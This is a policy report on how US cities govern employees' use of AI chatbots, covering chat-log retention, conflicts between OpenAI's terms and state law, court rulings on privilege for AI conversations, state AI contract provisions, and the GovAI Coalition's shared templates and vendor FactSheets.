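Seattle's export rule is the strongest of these because employees don't have to judge a chat's importance at the time. But it works only for approved tools, so a city also needs a rule requiring work accounts. The league recommends that IT staff find out whether each tool deletes its logs automatically and what export options it has, and that the city clerk decide where chat histories are stored.

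A city could also keep chats longer before deleting them, if its tool allows. Keeping every chat for three years would have saved the hiring scores in the example until about two months before the retention period ended. It would also preserve thousands of trivial chats, which staff would have to search and often release on request. A city could reduce that work by keeping chats longer only for departments such as personnel and purchasing, where a lost chat is most likely to matter in a lawsuit.

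## Where do vendors' terms conflict with local rules and state law?

A city can set its own retention period for chat logs only if the vendor's product and contract allow it. The same is true of many other city rules on AI tools. An employee who opens an account accepts the vendor's standard terms of service, usually by clicking. Some of those terms contradict the city's instructions to staff or state law.

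OpenAI's terms matter most for the cases in the released logs, because staff in Bellingham, Everett and Kingsland mostly used ChatGPT.

### How a vendor's terms end up applying

The standard way for a city to buy software is to publish its requirements, score the proposals, choose a vendor and negotiate a contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that many AI tools never go through this process. The study is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities had written standard agreements for IT purchases, with terms such as minimum data security and city ownership of the data a vendor collects, but these agreements protect a city only if someone negotiates with the vendor.

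One reason vendors' terms go unreviewed is the cost threshold, the price below which purchases skip bidding and contract review. An employee can put a cheap subscription on a city purchasing card, and a free chatbot doesn't need the card. An IT leader in one city told the researchers that the department often couldn't see such purchases until staff had made them. Cities set thresholds to save effort on small purchases, assuming that a low price means a low risk. That assumption works for pencils, but one employee in the study had used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor.

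Cooperative purchasing, which officials often call piggybacking, means buying under a contract that another government has already signed. Cities that bought AI this way often didn't reopen the contract to add their own terms. Such a contract is probably still much better for a city than a consumer tool's terms, but it reflects the first buyer's law and priorities.

Vendors can also add AI to a product that a city already has under contract. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Employees in other cities struggled to turn off new AI features in office software that their cities needed.

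Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI tools enter government outside the formal process. Nineteen interviews are too few to show that most tools do, and the researchers found their participants through personal contacts, which skewed the sample toward large cities. But small cities may well negotiate even less than large ones, since their employees felt least sure what to ask a vendor.

Local governments can require contracts for low-cost tools. One of the seven cities requires a scope of work and a contract even for donated products. Chapel Hill requires free AI services to go through the town's normal software procedure, which has a similar effect. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, partly to catch tools that their purchasing departments never saw.

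### Does an employee's click bind the city?

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT accounts, require anyone who signs up for an organization to "have the authority to accept these Terms on their behalf." Planners and clerks usually don't have that authority.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, addressed this problem for the Department of Commerce in *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012). One department employee had registered with three free photo websites, and another had subscribed to a video service with a government purchase card. Both had accepted terms that included unlimited indemnification, a promise to pay another party's legal losses.

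The office concluded that an employee who can't sign contracts for the government doesn't bind it by ticking a box, even if the service is free. An employee who can sign them, such as the cardholder, violates the Anti-Deficiency Act by agreeing to an unlimited indemnity, because the act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. The indemnity is unenforceable in both cases.

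A manager can't fix the problem by approving the unauthorized click afterwards, because the approval would probably violate the act too. The office told the department to renegotiate such terms or cancel the accounts.

The opinion is only an analogy for cities, because it doesn't bind state courts and the act covers only the federal government and the District of Columbia. But state courts often take a similar view of an employee's authority, and expect anyone dealing with a government to check what its employee may sign.

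By that reasoning, a Bellingham planner with a free ChatGPT account probably didn't commit the city to OpenAI's terms. Everett was in a weaker position because it bought ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees, and whoever approved the payments may have had the authority to accept the terms.

OpenAI treats using its service as agreeing to its terms, even if the user never clicks to accept them. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, used ChatGPT without logging in. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, courts judge such agreements case by case, mainly on whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms.

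If an employee's clicking to accept OpenAI's terms doesn't bind the city, the city can't easily rely on those terms either. They include OpenAI's promise that users own the output and its commitment to give 30 days' notice before changes that materially harm users, though that notice would go to the employee anyway. The terms may still bind the employee personally, which few people would expect.

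### Training and deletion

OpenAI may use prompts and outputs from individual accounts to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. Users can opt out of having their content train its models, but each employee has to do this separately, and a city can't easily check who has. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may still use the content for its other listed purposes, such as enforcing its policies.

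A rule against entering confidential information, like the League of Minnesota Cities' advice to enter only low-risk data, avoids most of this conflict if employees follow it. But employees sometimes enter such information anyway, as the Bellingham employee did by pasting in the code for tracking homeless encampments. The city could redact the code before releasing the log, but it couldn't redact OpenAI's copy.

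OpenAI makes the opposite promise to organizations that buy its business products. The 2023 version of its *Business Terms* reads, "We will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services." This promise is probably the clearest advantage of an enterprise tool, but not every vendor makes it. Three of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed described vendors that refused to let their city opt out of training, and two could not find out whether a vendor trained on their city's data.

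Account deletion is harder to reconcile with state law. OpenAI may delete an unpaid account after more than a year of inactivity, with advance notice. In the Washington example, the employee scored job applications in a free account and left on 30 June 2026. If that was a ChatGPT account, OpenAI could delete it from July 2027, almost two years before the city could lawfully discard the scores. The notice would go to the former employee, who has no particular reason to act on it.

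OpenAI's rule on corporate email addresses says it may move an account registered with a city address into the city's business account, if the city has one. The city's administrator could then read the employee's conversations and control access. This is a good reason for cities to require staff to sign up with a work address and, as San José does, to keep work chats in a separate account.

### Trade secrets and public records

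Vendors' terms seldom prevent a city from releasing its own chat logs. As between OpenAI and its individual users, the users own both what they type and what they get back. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement for businesses also lets customers keep ownership of their input. OpenAI would therefore have little basis for objecting if Bellingham released an employee's conversation.

The conflict is usually over information about the AI system. Vendors often told the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study that basic information, including answers to questions in a city's request for proposals, was their intellectual property. When one vendor called its model's performance "proprietary," the city's chief data officer turned the product down because that answer was unacceptable under city policy.

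That approach works only before a city signs. Afterwards, a public records request can leave officials caught between the requester and the vendor. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes an Idaho state agency that refused to reveal its formula for allocating benefits, claiming that it was a vendor's trade secret, so the people whose benefits depended on the formula couldn't check it.

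A contract normally can't cancel a duty that state law imposes, so a clause promising to keep everything about a product confidential doesn't settle whether a record is exempt from disclosure. But many public records laws protect genuine trade secrets, and a city that hasn't seen how a product works will struggle to dispute a vendor's claim that something is one. Before signing, a city could ask the vendor to mark the specific documents it considers secret and to accept that state law decides the rest.

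### Indemnification and damages

OpenAI's individual terms require a business or organization that uses the service to cover OpenAI's losses from other people's claims about that use. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found similar provisions in virtually all of them, which let the company demand compensation from users who break promises about copyright.

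Many states limit the debts their local governments may take on, often in the state constitution. An open-ended promise to pay someone else's legal costs can break those limits, much as it breaks the federal act, because a government cannot budget for an amount that has no ceiling.

OpenAI's clause applies only "to the extent permitted by law," so it has no effect where state law forbids the promise. The clause from one of the photo websites in the federal opinion had no such limit. OpenAI's wording removes most of the conflict on paper, but a city might still have to pay a lawyer to argue about what its state permits.

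The indemnity is also poorly suited to the way most city employees sign up. It binds organizations, so it probably doesn't bind a clerk who uses a personal account. It doesn't bind the city either if the clerk had no authority to accept it on the city's behalf. The city faces a greater risk when an authorized buyer accepts the terms with a purchasing card.

OpenAI's limits on its own liability don't create a debt for a city, but they reduce what it can recover. OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For a subscription costing $20 a month, the cap would be $240 after a year. Notifying residents of a leak of their personal data could cost a city far more. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, but to recover more, a city would first have to establish that the law doesn't allow it.

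Copyright is a particular concern for governments that publish AI-generated images. Newman and Sawicki found that the terms don't protect ordinary users against infringement claims, despite what well-known providers have told the public. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, do protect customers of its API, which lets developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI will cover claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions that depend partly on what the customer knew or should have known. A communications office making a flyer in a personal ChatGPT account doesn't get that protection.

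### Disputes in San Francisco

OpenAI requires individual users to settle most disputes through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. California law applies, and disputes that go to court are heard in San Francisco.

The choice of court and of California law is no hardship for San José, a California city an hour's drive from the court. Nashville would have to defend its interests under another state's law, which some governments can't legally agree to do. Arbitration is also awkward for a public body whose residents may expect to follow its lawsuits in open court.

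Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51% of the generative AI terms they studied, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online terms across several industries. But a substantial majority of the AI terms required users to settle disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction. The overwhelming majority also let the provider change the terms at any time, so a city attorney can't assume that terms reviewed a few months ago still apply.

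### Uses that the vendor forbids

OpenAI's terms are sometimes stricter than a city's policy. Under those terms, individual users may not use the chatbot's output about a person to make decisions about that person's job, housing or insurance, or for any other purpose that could affect the person legally or materially.

Nashville lets an official consult AI and then decide, and San José's 2023 guidelines allowed high-risk uses if several people reviewed them. OpenAI's rule has no exception for human review. An employee in either city who used a personal ChatGPT account to rank job applicants, then checked every score, could satisfy the city's rule on human oversight and still break OpenAI's terms.

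The penalty for violating OpenAI's terms could matter more than the violation itself. OpenAI would rarely find out about a violation, though a rejected applicant's lawyer might. If OpenAI did find out, it can suspend or delete the account, which may hold the only record of how the city treated the applicants.

A city could strengthen its own rules by adopting the vendor's restriction. Few employees will read OpenAI's terms, but a policy could tell them in one sentence not to use consumer chatbots for decisions about people.

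### Presenting AI text as human

OpenAI still forbids users to "represent that Output was human-generated when it was not." The ban is in its terms for individuals, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and in its *Education Terms* for teachers. Bellingham's IT director, by contrast, saw no need for staff to disclose AI use once they had reviewed the text, and many local policies require disclosure only for certain documents.

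These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a city that doesn't label a letter hasn't claimed that a person wrote it. Everett's letter to Representative Rick Larsen, which ChatGPT wrote and Mayor Cassie Franklin signed, probably didn't break the ban. The case would be different if Larsen's office had asked who wrote it and the city had named a staff member.

Bellingham's reply to a senior citizen who couldn't pay his utilities is closer to the line, because "I hear your frustration" suggests that someone felt sympathy and put it into words. But the official who sent it may have felt sorry for him, and the sentence contains no direct claim about who wrote it.

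OpenAI's rule in effect bans lying about authorship, which a city should want in any case. It doesn't give residents the right to know that AI wrote a message, and a resident who felt deceived would have little power to enforce a contract between OpenAI and its user. Oregon's short labels would satisfy OpenAI's rule and also inform the reader.

### Chatbots and legal advice

Governments can usually withhold confidential advice from their lawyers, both in lawsuits and under public records laws. An employee who pastes the city attorney's memo into a consumer chatbot may put that protection at risk.

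The New York ruling against Bradley Heppner, a business executive charged with fraud, shows how. *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) considered about 31 documents that recorded his conversations with the chatbot Claude. Heppner knew he was a target of the investigation and used Claude to work out his defense strategy, without any suggestion from his lawyers. He later shared the results with them. FBI agents seized the documents from his home.

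Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Rakoff found that Heppner's conversations with Claude failed at least two of these conditions. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself to defeat the claim. Heppner also had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on the conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

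The privacy policy was only one of the grounds for the ruling, so Heppner would probably have lost without it. A footnote in the ruling matters more for cities. Heppner's lawyers suggested that some of what he typed was privileged because it came from them. Rakoff answered that Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told any other third party. A court that followed this reasoning could find that a city attorney's memo lost its privilege when somebody pasted it into a free account.

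Several courts protected AI conversations that month or later. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the Michigan court that called ChatGPT a tool, not a person, also warned that the opposite view would destroy protection in nearly every modern drafting environment, according to Kilpatrick's *Recent Decisions Spark Questions on Generative AI, Privilege, and Privacy Expectations*. A federal court in Colorado agreed in March, in *Morgan v. V2X*. The law firm Jones Walker reported that a New York state court also protected AI-assisted work in *Assini v. Hayward*.

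The Texas Business Court joined them on 3 June, in a dispute between two automotive companies. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), Judge Grant Dorfman read the ChatGPT conversations privately and ruled that chats a non-lawyer had while preparing for a lawsuit could qualify for protection. But he ordered the plaintiff to disclose any materials from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT, along with some pages that didn't qualify.

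For cities, the most important difference between the rulings is the legal doctrine. Legal representation may also explain part of the split, since the plaintiffs in Michigan and Colorado represented themselves while Heppner had lawyers, but it doesn't explain the Texas ruling, where the plaintiff was a company. The Michigan, Colorado and Texas rulings concern work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. A party loses that protection only by revealing the material to an opponent or making it much likelier that an opponent will get it, and giving it to a software company usually does neither. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose, so these rulings offer little protection to a city that has pasted ordinary legal advice, say about a zoning change, into an AI tool.

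The Colorado court also barred everyone in the case from entering confidential information into an AI platform unless the contract prohibits the provider from training on the input or disclosing it to third parties, according to Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026). Consumer ChatGPT probably wouldn't qualify, because its contract allows training unless the user opts out. An enterprise contract could qualify, depending on its wording. A city employee handling documents from a lawsuit should check the court's order before uploading anything, even to an approved tool.

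An enterprise contract doesn't make a conversation privileged, however. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) points out that confidentiality is only one of the requirements for privilege, so staff who discuss legal strategy with a secure chatbot, without a lawyer's involvement, may still have to hand over the conversation. Kingsland's city manager asked ChatGPT to reword an email so that it wouldn't sound as if the city had broken the law, and an enterprise account would not have made that exchange legal advice.

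### What 215 state contracts contain

Governments could resolve many of these conflicts by negotiating contracts, but they often don't. For the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah.

| Type of provision | Share of all provisions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, such as indemnification | 77% | 2,900 |
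| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity, such as encryption and breach notices | 3.0% | 110 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 90 |

With about 90 fairness and accountability provisions across 215 contracts, more than half of the contracts must have had none.

Counting provisions is a crude way to judge a contract, because one strong right to audit a vendor may protect a government more than ten vague promises. Boilerplate can matter too, since it includes the indemnification clauses that may conflict with state debt limits. The contracts cover many kinds of AI, not only chatbots, and they come from state governments, which generally have more lawyers than cities. The figures are better evidence that AI-specific protections are rare than that any particular contract is bad.

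In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency bought a system that flagged suspected fraud, and over two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari found no meaningful provisions for transparency, bias testing or independent audits in the contract for that system or in the one for its replacement. Such provisions might have exposed the errors sooner, but only if the agency had used them.

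Cooperative purchasing can spread these gaps, as well as good terms, to dozens of governments. Kim and Kesari also examined a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy organization. More than four in five came through the cooperative program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt.

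The contracts in that collection lasted seven years on average. A contract of that length that a state signed in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would run until late 2029. Cities also have to sign contracts for many products before they can try them. After problems appeared in use, three of the employees in Johnson and colleagues' study regretted terms they had negotiated.

### What an enterprise contract changes

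The table compares OpenAI's terms for individuals with what a city could get from an enterprise contract with any vendor.

| Conflict | OpenAI's individual terms | With an enterprise contract |
|---|---|---|
| Training on city data | Allowed unless the user opts out | Usually resolved, if the vendor agrees in writing |
| Deletion before the retention period ends | Possible after a year's inactivity on an unpaid account | Partly resolved, because the city controls the accounts but must still choose the right settings |
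| Trade secrets in public records | Users own their prompts and outputs | Remains for information about the system itself |
| Indemnification | Organizations owe it as far as the law allows | Resolved if the city removes or limits the clause |
| Vendor's liability | $100, or 12 months' fees if higher | Open to negotiation, but a cap is likely to remain |
| Courts and governing law | Arbitration, California law, San Francisco courts | Resolved if the vendor accepts local law and courts |
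| Decisions about people | Forbidden if they could have a legal or material impact | Depends on the contract, and the city's own limits still apply |
| Privileged legal advice | At risk, under Rakoff's reasoning | Stronger claim to confidentiality, but chats without a lawyer may not qualify |

An enterprise contract helps most with conflicts over data use, because vendors already promise not to train on business customers' information. It helps less with retention, because the city still has to find out how long a product stores conversations. King County's Copilot setting, for example, is 30 days. Ending the contract can put all of a city's logs at risk, so the city should export them before the subscription runs out.

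OpenAI's service terms may override clauses a city has negotiated. They state that if they conflict with a customer's agreement, "the Service Terms will control," and OpenAI defines that agreement to include any other contract covering the customer's use. A page that OpenAI updates online could therefore take precedence over a retention period or feature ban the city negotiated. A city should have the quoted provision removed, or state in its own contract that the negotiated terms come first.

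Whether a vendor will agree to change its terms depends on the city's leverage. One city in Johnson and colleagues' study described a contract that limited the city to five support calls. Employees who could reject a purchase themselves felt able to refuse bad terms, while others ran AI reviews but couldn't stop a purchase that failed the review. Refusing is also much easier with a separate chatbot than with AI features inside the office software that every department uses.

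## Does sharing templates and bargaining power work?

A small city has little power to change a vendor's contract and few staff to write an AI policy. Cities have tried to solve both problems by working together, mostly through the GovAI Coalition, which San José started. Sharing documents has made policies easier to write. There is much less evidence that it has made vendors more open or more willing to accept a city's terms.

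### Why so many policies read alike

Many governments start from the same text. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) is a template with placeholders for the agency's name. In one passage, the agency aims to involve the public in reviewing and deploying high-risk AI. San José's document on governance roles has nearly the same passage.

The coalition's policy template also provides a standard outline covering guiding principles, staff roles, AI reviews, incident response, prohibited uses, procedures for retiring systems, and enforcement, according to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024). The coalition aligned its templates with federal documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework, so a city that had never seen the template could end up with similar principles by reading the federal framework.

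Other governments copy from their peers. Cortez, Colorado, drew on five earlier policies, and Eureka, California, mostly followed Sonoma County's.

The lists of bans may look alike for another reason. The GovAI Coalition (2025) suggested that members choose their "red-lines", confirm that no department is already crossing them, and then add them to the prohibited uses. Checking first keeps a city from accidentally banning software that its police rely on, but it also means that a new ban doesn't stop anything departments are already doing. That may be why San José's list includes social scoring but very little that a clerk might do with a chatbot.

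### From 50 agencies to more than 900

When San José's staff asked companies in 2023 how their products handled privacy and data, the companies were hesitant to answer. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, staff in other governments had the same trouble, so San José called a meeting in the first week of November. About 50 agencies took part. Members wrote the group's first templates in four months, with five San José employees coordinating, and the group published them on 13 March 2024.

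The coalition had more than 150 member agencies by then and more than 850 by August 2025. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports more than 900 agencies and more than 3,000 individual members. The coalition therefore added about 700 agencies in its first 17 months as a public body, but only about 50 in the next eight months. Nine hundred agencies would be about 4% of American cities and counties, and the coalition's actual share is lower because some members are state, federal or foreign agencies.

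Joining the GovAI Coalition doesn't commit an agency to much. *Government AI Coalition*, a set of slides from an early meeting, described formal adoption of the coalition's vendor form as optional. The coalition hoped that 100 agencies would adopt policies or practices based on its templates by March 2025. That August, it reported that members had created such policies but didn't say how many. Johnson and colleagues found that cities adopt the templates selectively.

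In April 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. The city expected federal approval to take about nine months, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. The coalition has since become a "fiscally sponsored" project of the Hopewell Fund, an established nonprofit that receives grants on its behalf. The coalition is looking for its first executive director, as Industry Insider — California's *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot* reported. It was due to start reviewing applications on 16 September and does not appear to have announced an appointment. Khaled Tawfik, San José's chief information officer, still chairs the board.

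The coalition will need more money than it has announced so far. The Packard Foundation's *Hopewell Fund* page lists two grants for the coalition in 2026, $118,000 for the move out of San José's city government and $450,000 for general support over three years, or $150,000 a year. The GovAI Coalition's *Executive Director* advertisement offers a salary of at least $185,000, so the general support grant would not cover the director's salary.

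The coalition plans to raise the rest partly from paid events, training and private sponsors. Sponsorship could create a conflict of interest, because the companies most interested in sponsoring a network of government AI buyers are those that sell AI to governments. The coalition could reduce the problem by disclosing a company's sponsorship next to any form it submits to the public registry.

### The FactSheet, the agreement and the contract hub

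Besides the policy template, the GovAI Coalition offers three main tools for dealing with vendors. The best known is the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which the coalition compares to a nutrition label. Vendors complete 18 fields and answer six further questions. The table groups the fields and questions by subject.

| Subject | What the vendor fills in |
|---|---|
| Product and use | Vendor name, system name, overview, purpose, intended domain |
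| How the vendor built it | Training data, test data, model information, update procedure |
| How it performs | Inputs and outputs, performance metrics, bias, robustness, optimal conditions, poor conditions, explanation of results |
| Law and security | Jurisdiction considerations, data protection |
| Further questions | Monitoring and human override, management of bias, studies of bias or accuracy, ways to report problems, accessibility, the vendor's responsible AI strategy |

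Some fields are demanding. A vendor has to state whether it obtained all its training data legally, what kinds of errors the system makes, and what makes them more likely. It also has to say whether a customer can stay on the current model when a new one comes out, which matters to a city that has reviewed only the current one.

The Vendor Agreement is a contract addendum with ten provisions. According to Polsky and Doty's *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (2024), the vendor must complete a FactSheet and keep it accurate, explain how the system produces its outputs, and show that it manages bias effectively. Other provisions cover performance, human oversight, incident response and audits. A city's lawyers adapt the text, and the purchasing office attaches it to the request for proposals and then to the contract.

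A FactSheet by itself is only a statement, but once the addendum is part of a contract, a false FactSheet could be a breach. The addendum doesn't cover free chatbots, which staff use on the vendor's terms.

The third tool is a contract-sharing hub that the coalition runs with Pavilion, a purchasing platform. By August 2025, the hub held more than 50 contracts that other governments could look at or use.

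### What vendors write on the form

In its 2024 plan, the coalition aimed to have 200 FactSheets in its registry by March 2025, but five months after that deadline it had just over 50. Its members had shared more than 50 accounts of how they use AI, exceeding the target of 45. Governments seem to have been much more willing than vendors to share information with governments in the coalition. The registry undercounts the vendors that have completed a FactSheet, though, because some fill one in for a single city's purchase and never submit it to the coalition.

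The best evidence on the answers comes from *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 39 completed FactSheets. Two reviewers scored how much each one disclosed, from one (little or nothing) to three (substantial), using a scale from the Center for Democracy and Technology. The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public employees.

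Vendors did best at explaining what their product is for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, only seven gave a substantial answer, while ten received the middle score and 22 the lowest. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed.

Performance reporting was no better. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a figure that a city couldn't check, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data.

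Many of the vendors' answers read like advertisements, including one that described a product that would "revolutionize government operations". Asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. That figure is useful to a manager, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

These results probably make vendors as a group look better than they are, because companies that refused to fill in the form aren't among the 39. The scores also measure only how much vendors disclosed, so a detailed answer could score well even if it were false. The coalition's review mostly checks that a form is complete. Kuehnert and colleagues partnered with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, so any resulting bias would more likely have made them too kind than too harsh.

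Vendors gave several reasons for limiting what they disclosed on the form. Some saw it mainly as a way to reach customers, since the registry is public and searchable. Some worried about competitors, who can use public records law to read whatever a company sends a government. "Everything's FOIAed," one said. Laws that help residents see what their city buys can therefore lead vendors to disclose less. Small companies that build on another firm's model often can't answer the question about training data, because the firm hasn't told them.

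Vendors might give better answers about their methods on a confidential second version of the form, and access to some FactSheets is already restricted. But a city would still have to defend the secrecy if someone requested the document, and a vendor's test results seldom justify keeping them secret. Polsky and Doty describe a company that refused to disclose the accuracy of its translation software, calling it proprietary, while an agency was trying to compare bids.

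Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on it. One vendor, for instance, wrote that it controls bias through mandatory human review. A city can then ask who reviews the answers, how many they check and what they have found. A privacy specialist in a large city said that one vendor answered as well as it could because it trusted that the form wasn't a "gotcha".

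A city would learn more from testing a product than from reading its FactSheet. If one chatbot's FactSheet lists 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" and another's lists no figure, the city can't tell which chatbot is better. It could instead give both the same 100 questions that residents have asked its call center, and have staff who know the answers mark the responses.

San Antonio did something like this for years, running nearly 30 trials of new technology, according to *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025). Royall, who led the team and chaired one of the coalition's first working groups, reports that image-sorting software trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed in San Antonio. A FactSheet could have warned the city only if the vendor had said where its data came from, the detail vendors most often leave out.

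### Are cities stronger together?

Pooling could give local governments more bargaining power, because a company that could ignore one city might not ignore hundreds. Sharma and Adler (2024) point out in *The Power of the Collective Purse* that state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on purchases in 2019, more than twice the federal government's $586 billion. Vendors could gain too, by filling in one form instead of a different questionnaire for each customer.

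Royall's experience supports the first half of the argument. When San Antonio added responsible AI requirements to its large purchases, the team found that one city lacked the market power to make them work. San Antonio has well over a million residents, so most cities would have even less market power.

The evidence that cities do better by bargaining together is weaker. Sharma and Adler write that coalition members struggled to get FactSheets individually and had more success as a group, but they give no figures. They also acknowledge that nobody has fully tested whether the coalition can match the power of large AI companies. The $1.3 trillion is a weak measure of the coalition's bargaining power, since most of it pays for things like roads and buildings, and cities can't withhold that money to get better terms from AI companies.

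In most cases, coalition members don't buy together. They ask vendors the same questions but sign separate contracts, so a vendor that refuses the Vendor Agreement risks losing only one customer at a time. Polsky and Doty predicted in 2024 that any vendor contracting with a coalition member would have to follow the standard clauses, but the coalition's rules let each agency decide which documents to adopt. Doty worked for San José, as the article discloses. The coalition doesn't appear to have published how many vendors have signed or refused the agreement.

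Cooperative purchasing would actually pool cities' bargaining power. Suppose 40 cities each want 500 chatbot licenses. A vendor might refuse to change its training or liability terms for one city but negotiate over a joint order for 20,000 licenses. Royall proposes writing performance standards into these joint contracts, so that vendors who meet them can sell to many cities at once. The cities would have to agree on the terms beforehand, and enough of them would have to be willing to reject the deal. Few could do so if the AI were part of the office software they already depend on.

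The GovAI Coalition is moving toward cooperative purchasing of generative AI. According to the agenda for its summit on 9 to 11 December 2026, participants will receive the coalition's documents on the subject. Its new structure may not help, though. Board members will serve as individuals instead of representing their cities, so the board's votes can't commit any city to a purchase or a boycott.

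### Everett's template, Bellingham's chatbot

Everett and Bellingham wrote their policies in very different ways. Sanford reported that Everett modeled its policy on the coalition's template. The city had already given staff provisional guidelines in June 2024, and city employee unions commented on the new draft in July 2025. Everett made its own choices where it had a reason to, such as limiting most staff to Copilot.

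In Bellingham, an IT employee spent more than a year asking ChatGPT questions about AI policy, and in one prompt asked it to create an example policy for a city government. In the draft that the city sent to union leaders in spring 2025, seven of the ten guiding principles appear partly copied from ChatGPT's answers. The main change was replacing "AI system" with "solution". A sentence about encouraging AI "while maintaining transparency, accountability, and respect for citizens' privacy and rights" matched ChatGPT's almost word for word.

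The city's IT director, Don Burdick, defended the method, saying that staff had vetted the text and that there had been "a lot of back-and-forth". That is a fair defense of starting with a chatbot, since Everett also started with someone else's text. But "solution" is a worse term than the one it replaced, because it could mean almost any software. Unless the draft defines it, employees can't tell which products the principles cover.

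Officials in both cities agreed to ban AI from screening job applicants, scoring people's social behavior or making decisions entirely by itself. Everett planned to ban autonomous weapons too. The template and the chatbot therefore led to fairly similar rules, but Everett can find out where its wording came from. If a department objects to a clause, the city can ask the coalition why it is there and how other members have applied it. ChatGPT may well have drawn on other cities' published policies, but Bellingham has no way to know which ones, or whether they worked.

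### What a city should change before copying

Coates' Canons warns that borrowed terms can be impractical. State law makes the problem worse, because the same sentence can have different effects from state to state.

If a California city copied an AI notetaker rule written for North Carolina, where one participant's consent to recording is enough, its staff could break the law by following it.

Copying a clause from another city's policy can also change its effect in a way that a city attorney checking only for errors would miss. Louisville's human review rule helped it withhold its chatbot logs, but the same words in a Washington city's policy would probably not change what that city had to release.

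Templates written within a state avoid much of this trouble. The League of Minnesota Cities based its data levels on the state's definition of public data, so a Minnesota clerk can apply them directly. The table compares sources a city might use for its wording.

| Source of the wording | Example | Fit with state law | Can the city ask why a rule is there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National template | Everett, from the GovAI Coalition | The city has to check | Yes |
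| Another government's policy | Eureka, from Sonoma County | Usually good within one state | Yes, by calling |
| State league or association | League of Minnesota Cities; Arkansas's association of counties | Usually the best | Yes |
| Chatbot | Bellingham's draft | Unknown until someone checks | No |

A good local template doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In Arkansas, only one county had done so by May 2026.

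Council members often vote on policies they didn't write. To help them, the National League of Cities has worked with the coalition and the American Association for the Advancement of Science on a guide to what elected officials need to know about AI. Participants in the December summit will receive it. A council that understands AI is more likely to notice a clause that doesn't suit its city.

For a small town, copying a template is still far better than starting from nothing, because it saves weeks of work. Small communities also helped produce the coalition's templates. Sharma and Adler report that Nederland, Colorado, with 1,500 residents, ran the working group on uses of language models, and that Lebanon, New Hampshire, with about 15,000, ran the one on small governments. A town that borrows a template should spend the time it saves on the parts that depend on state law, mainly recording,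 public records and retention, and have its attorney read those closely.

An agency can copy another's policy more easily than it can copy the staff who carry it out. San José's policy depends on a privacy officer who coordinates AI reviews. The coalition tells small agencies that an existing employee can volunteer as the "AI Expert", hold several of the necessary roles at once and learn on the job. That is realistic, but the person judging a vendor's FactSheet may then be a town's only IT employee, reading answers that specialists found too vague to evaluate. Such a town would learn more from a neighbor that has already used the product. The coalition's 2024 registry design allowed for this by letting agencies describe their experience with each vendor alongside the vendor's own account.

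## How much can states and Congress override?

A city can normally tell its staff how to use chatbots without a new law, because it employs them and can set conditions on their work. It also buys its own software, so it can refuse a vendor's terms.

But the city gets these powers from its state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the US Supreme Court held that a state can change or take away a city's powers as it likes. Many states give cities home rule, which lets them use broad authority over local affairs without asking the legislature each time. Other cities have only the powers their state has specifically granted. Even with home rule, state law usually overrides a local rule that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and federal law can preempt state and local rules too.

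Union contracts can also override an AI policy. WaTech's policy requires Washington's state agencies with unionized staff to include a sentence saying that the collective bargaining agreement takes precedence if the two conflict. A unionized city's contract would probably take precedence even without that sentence.

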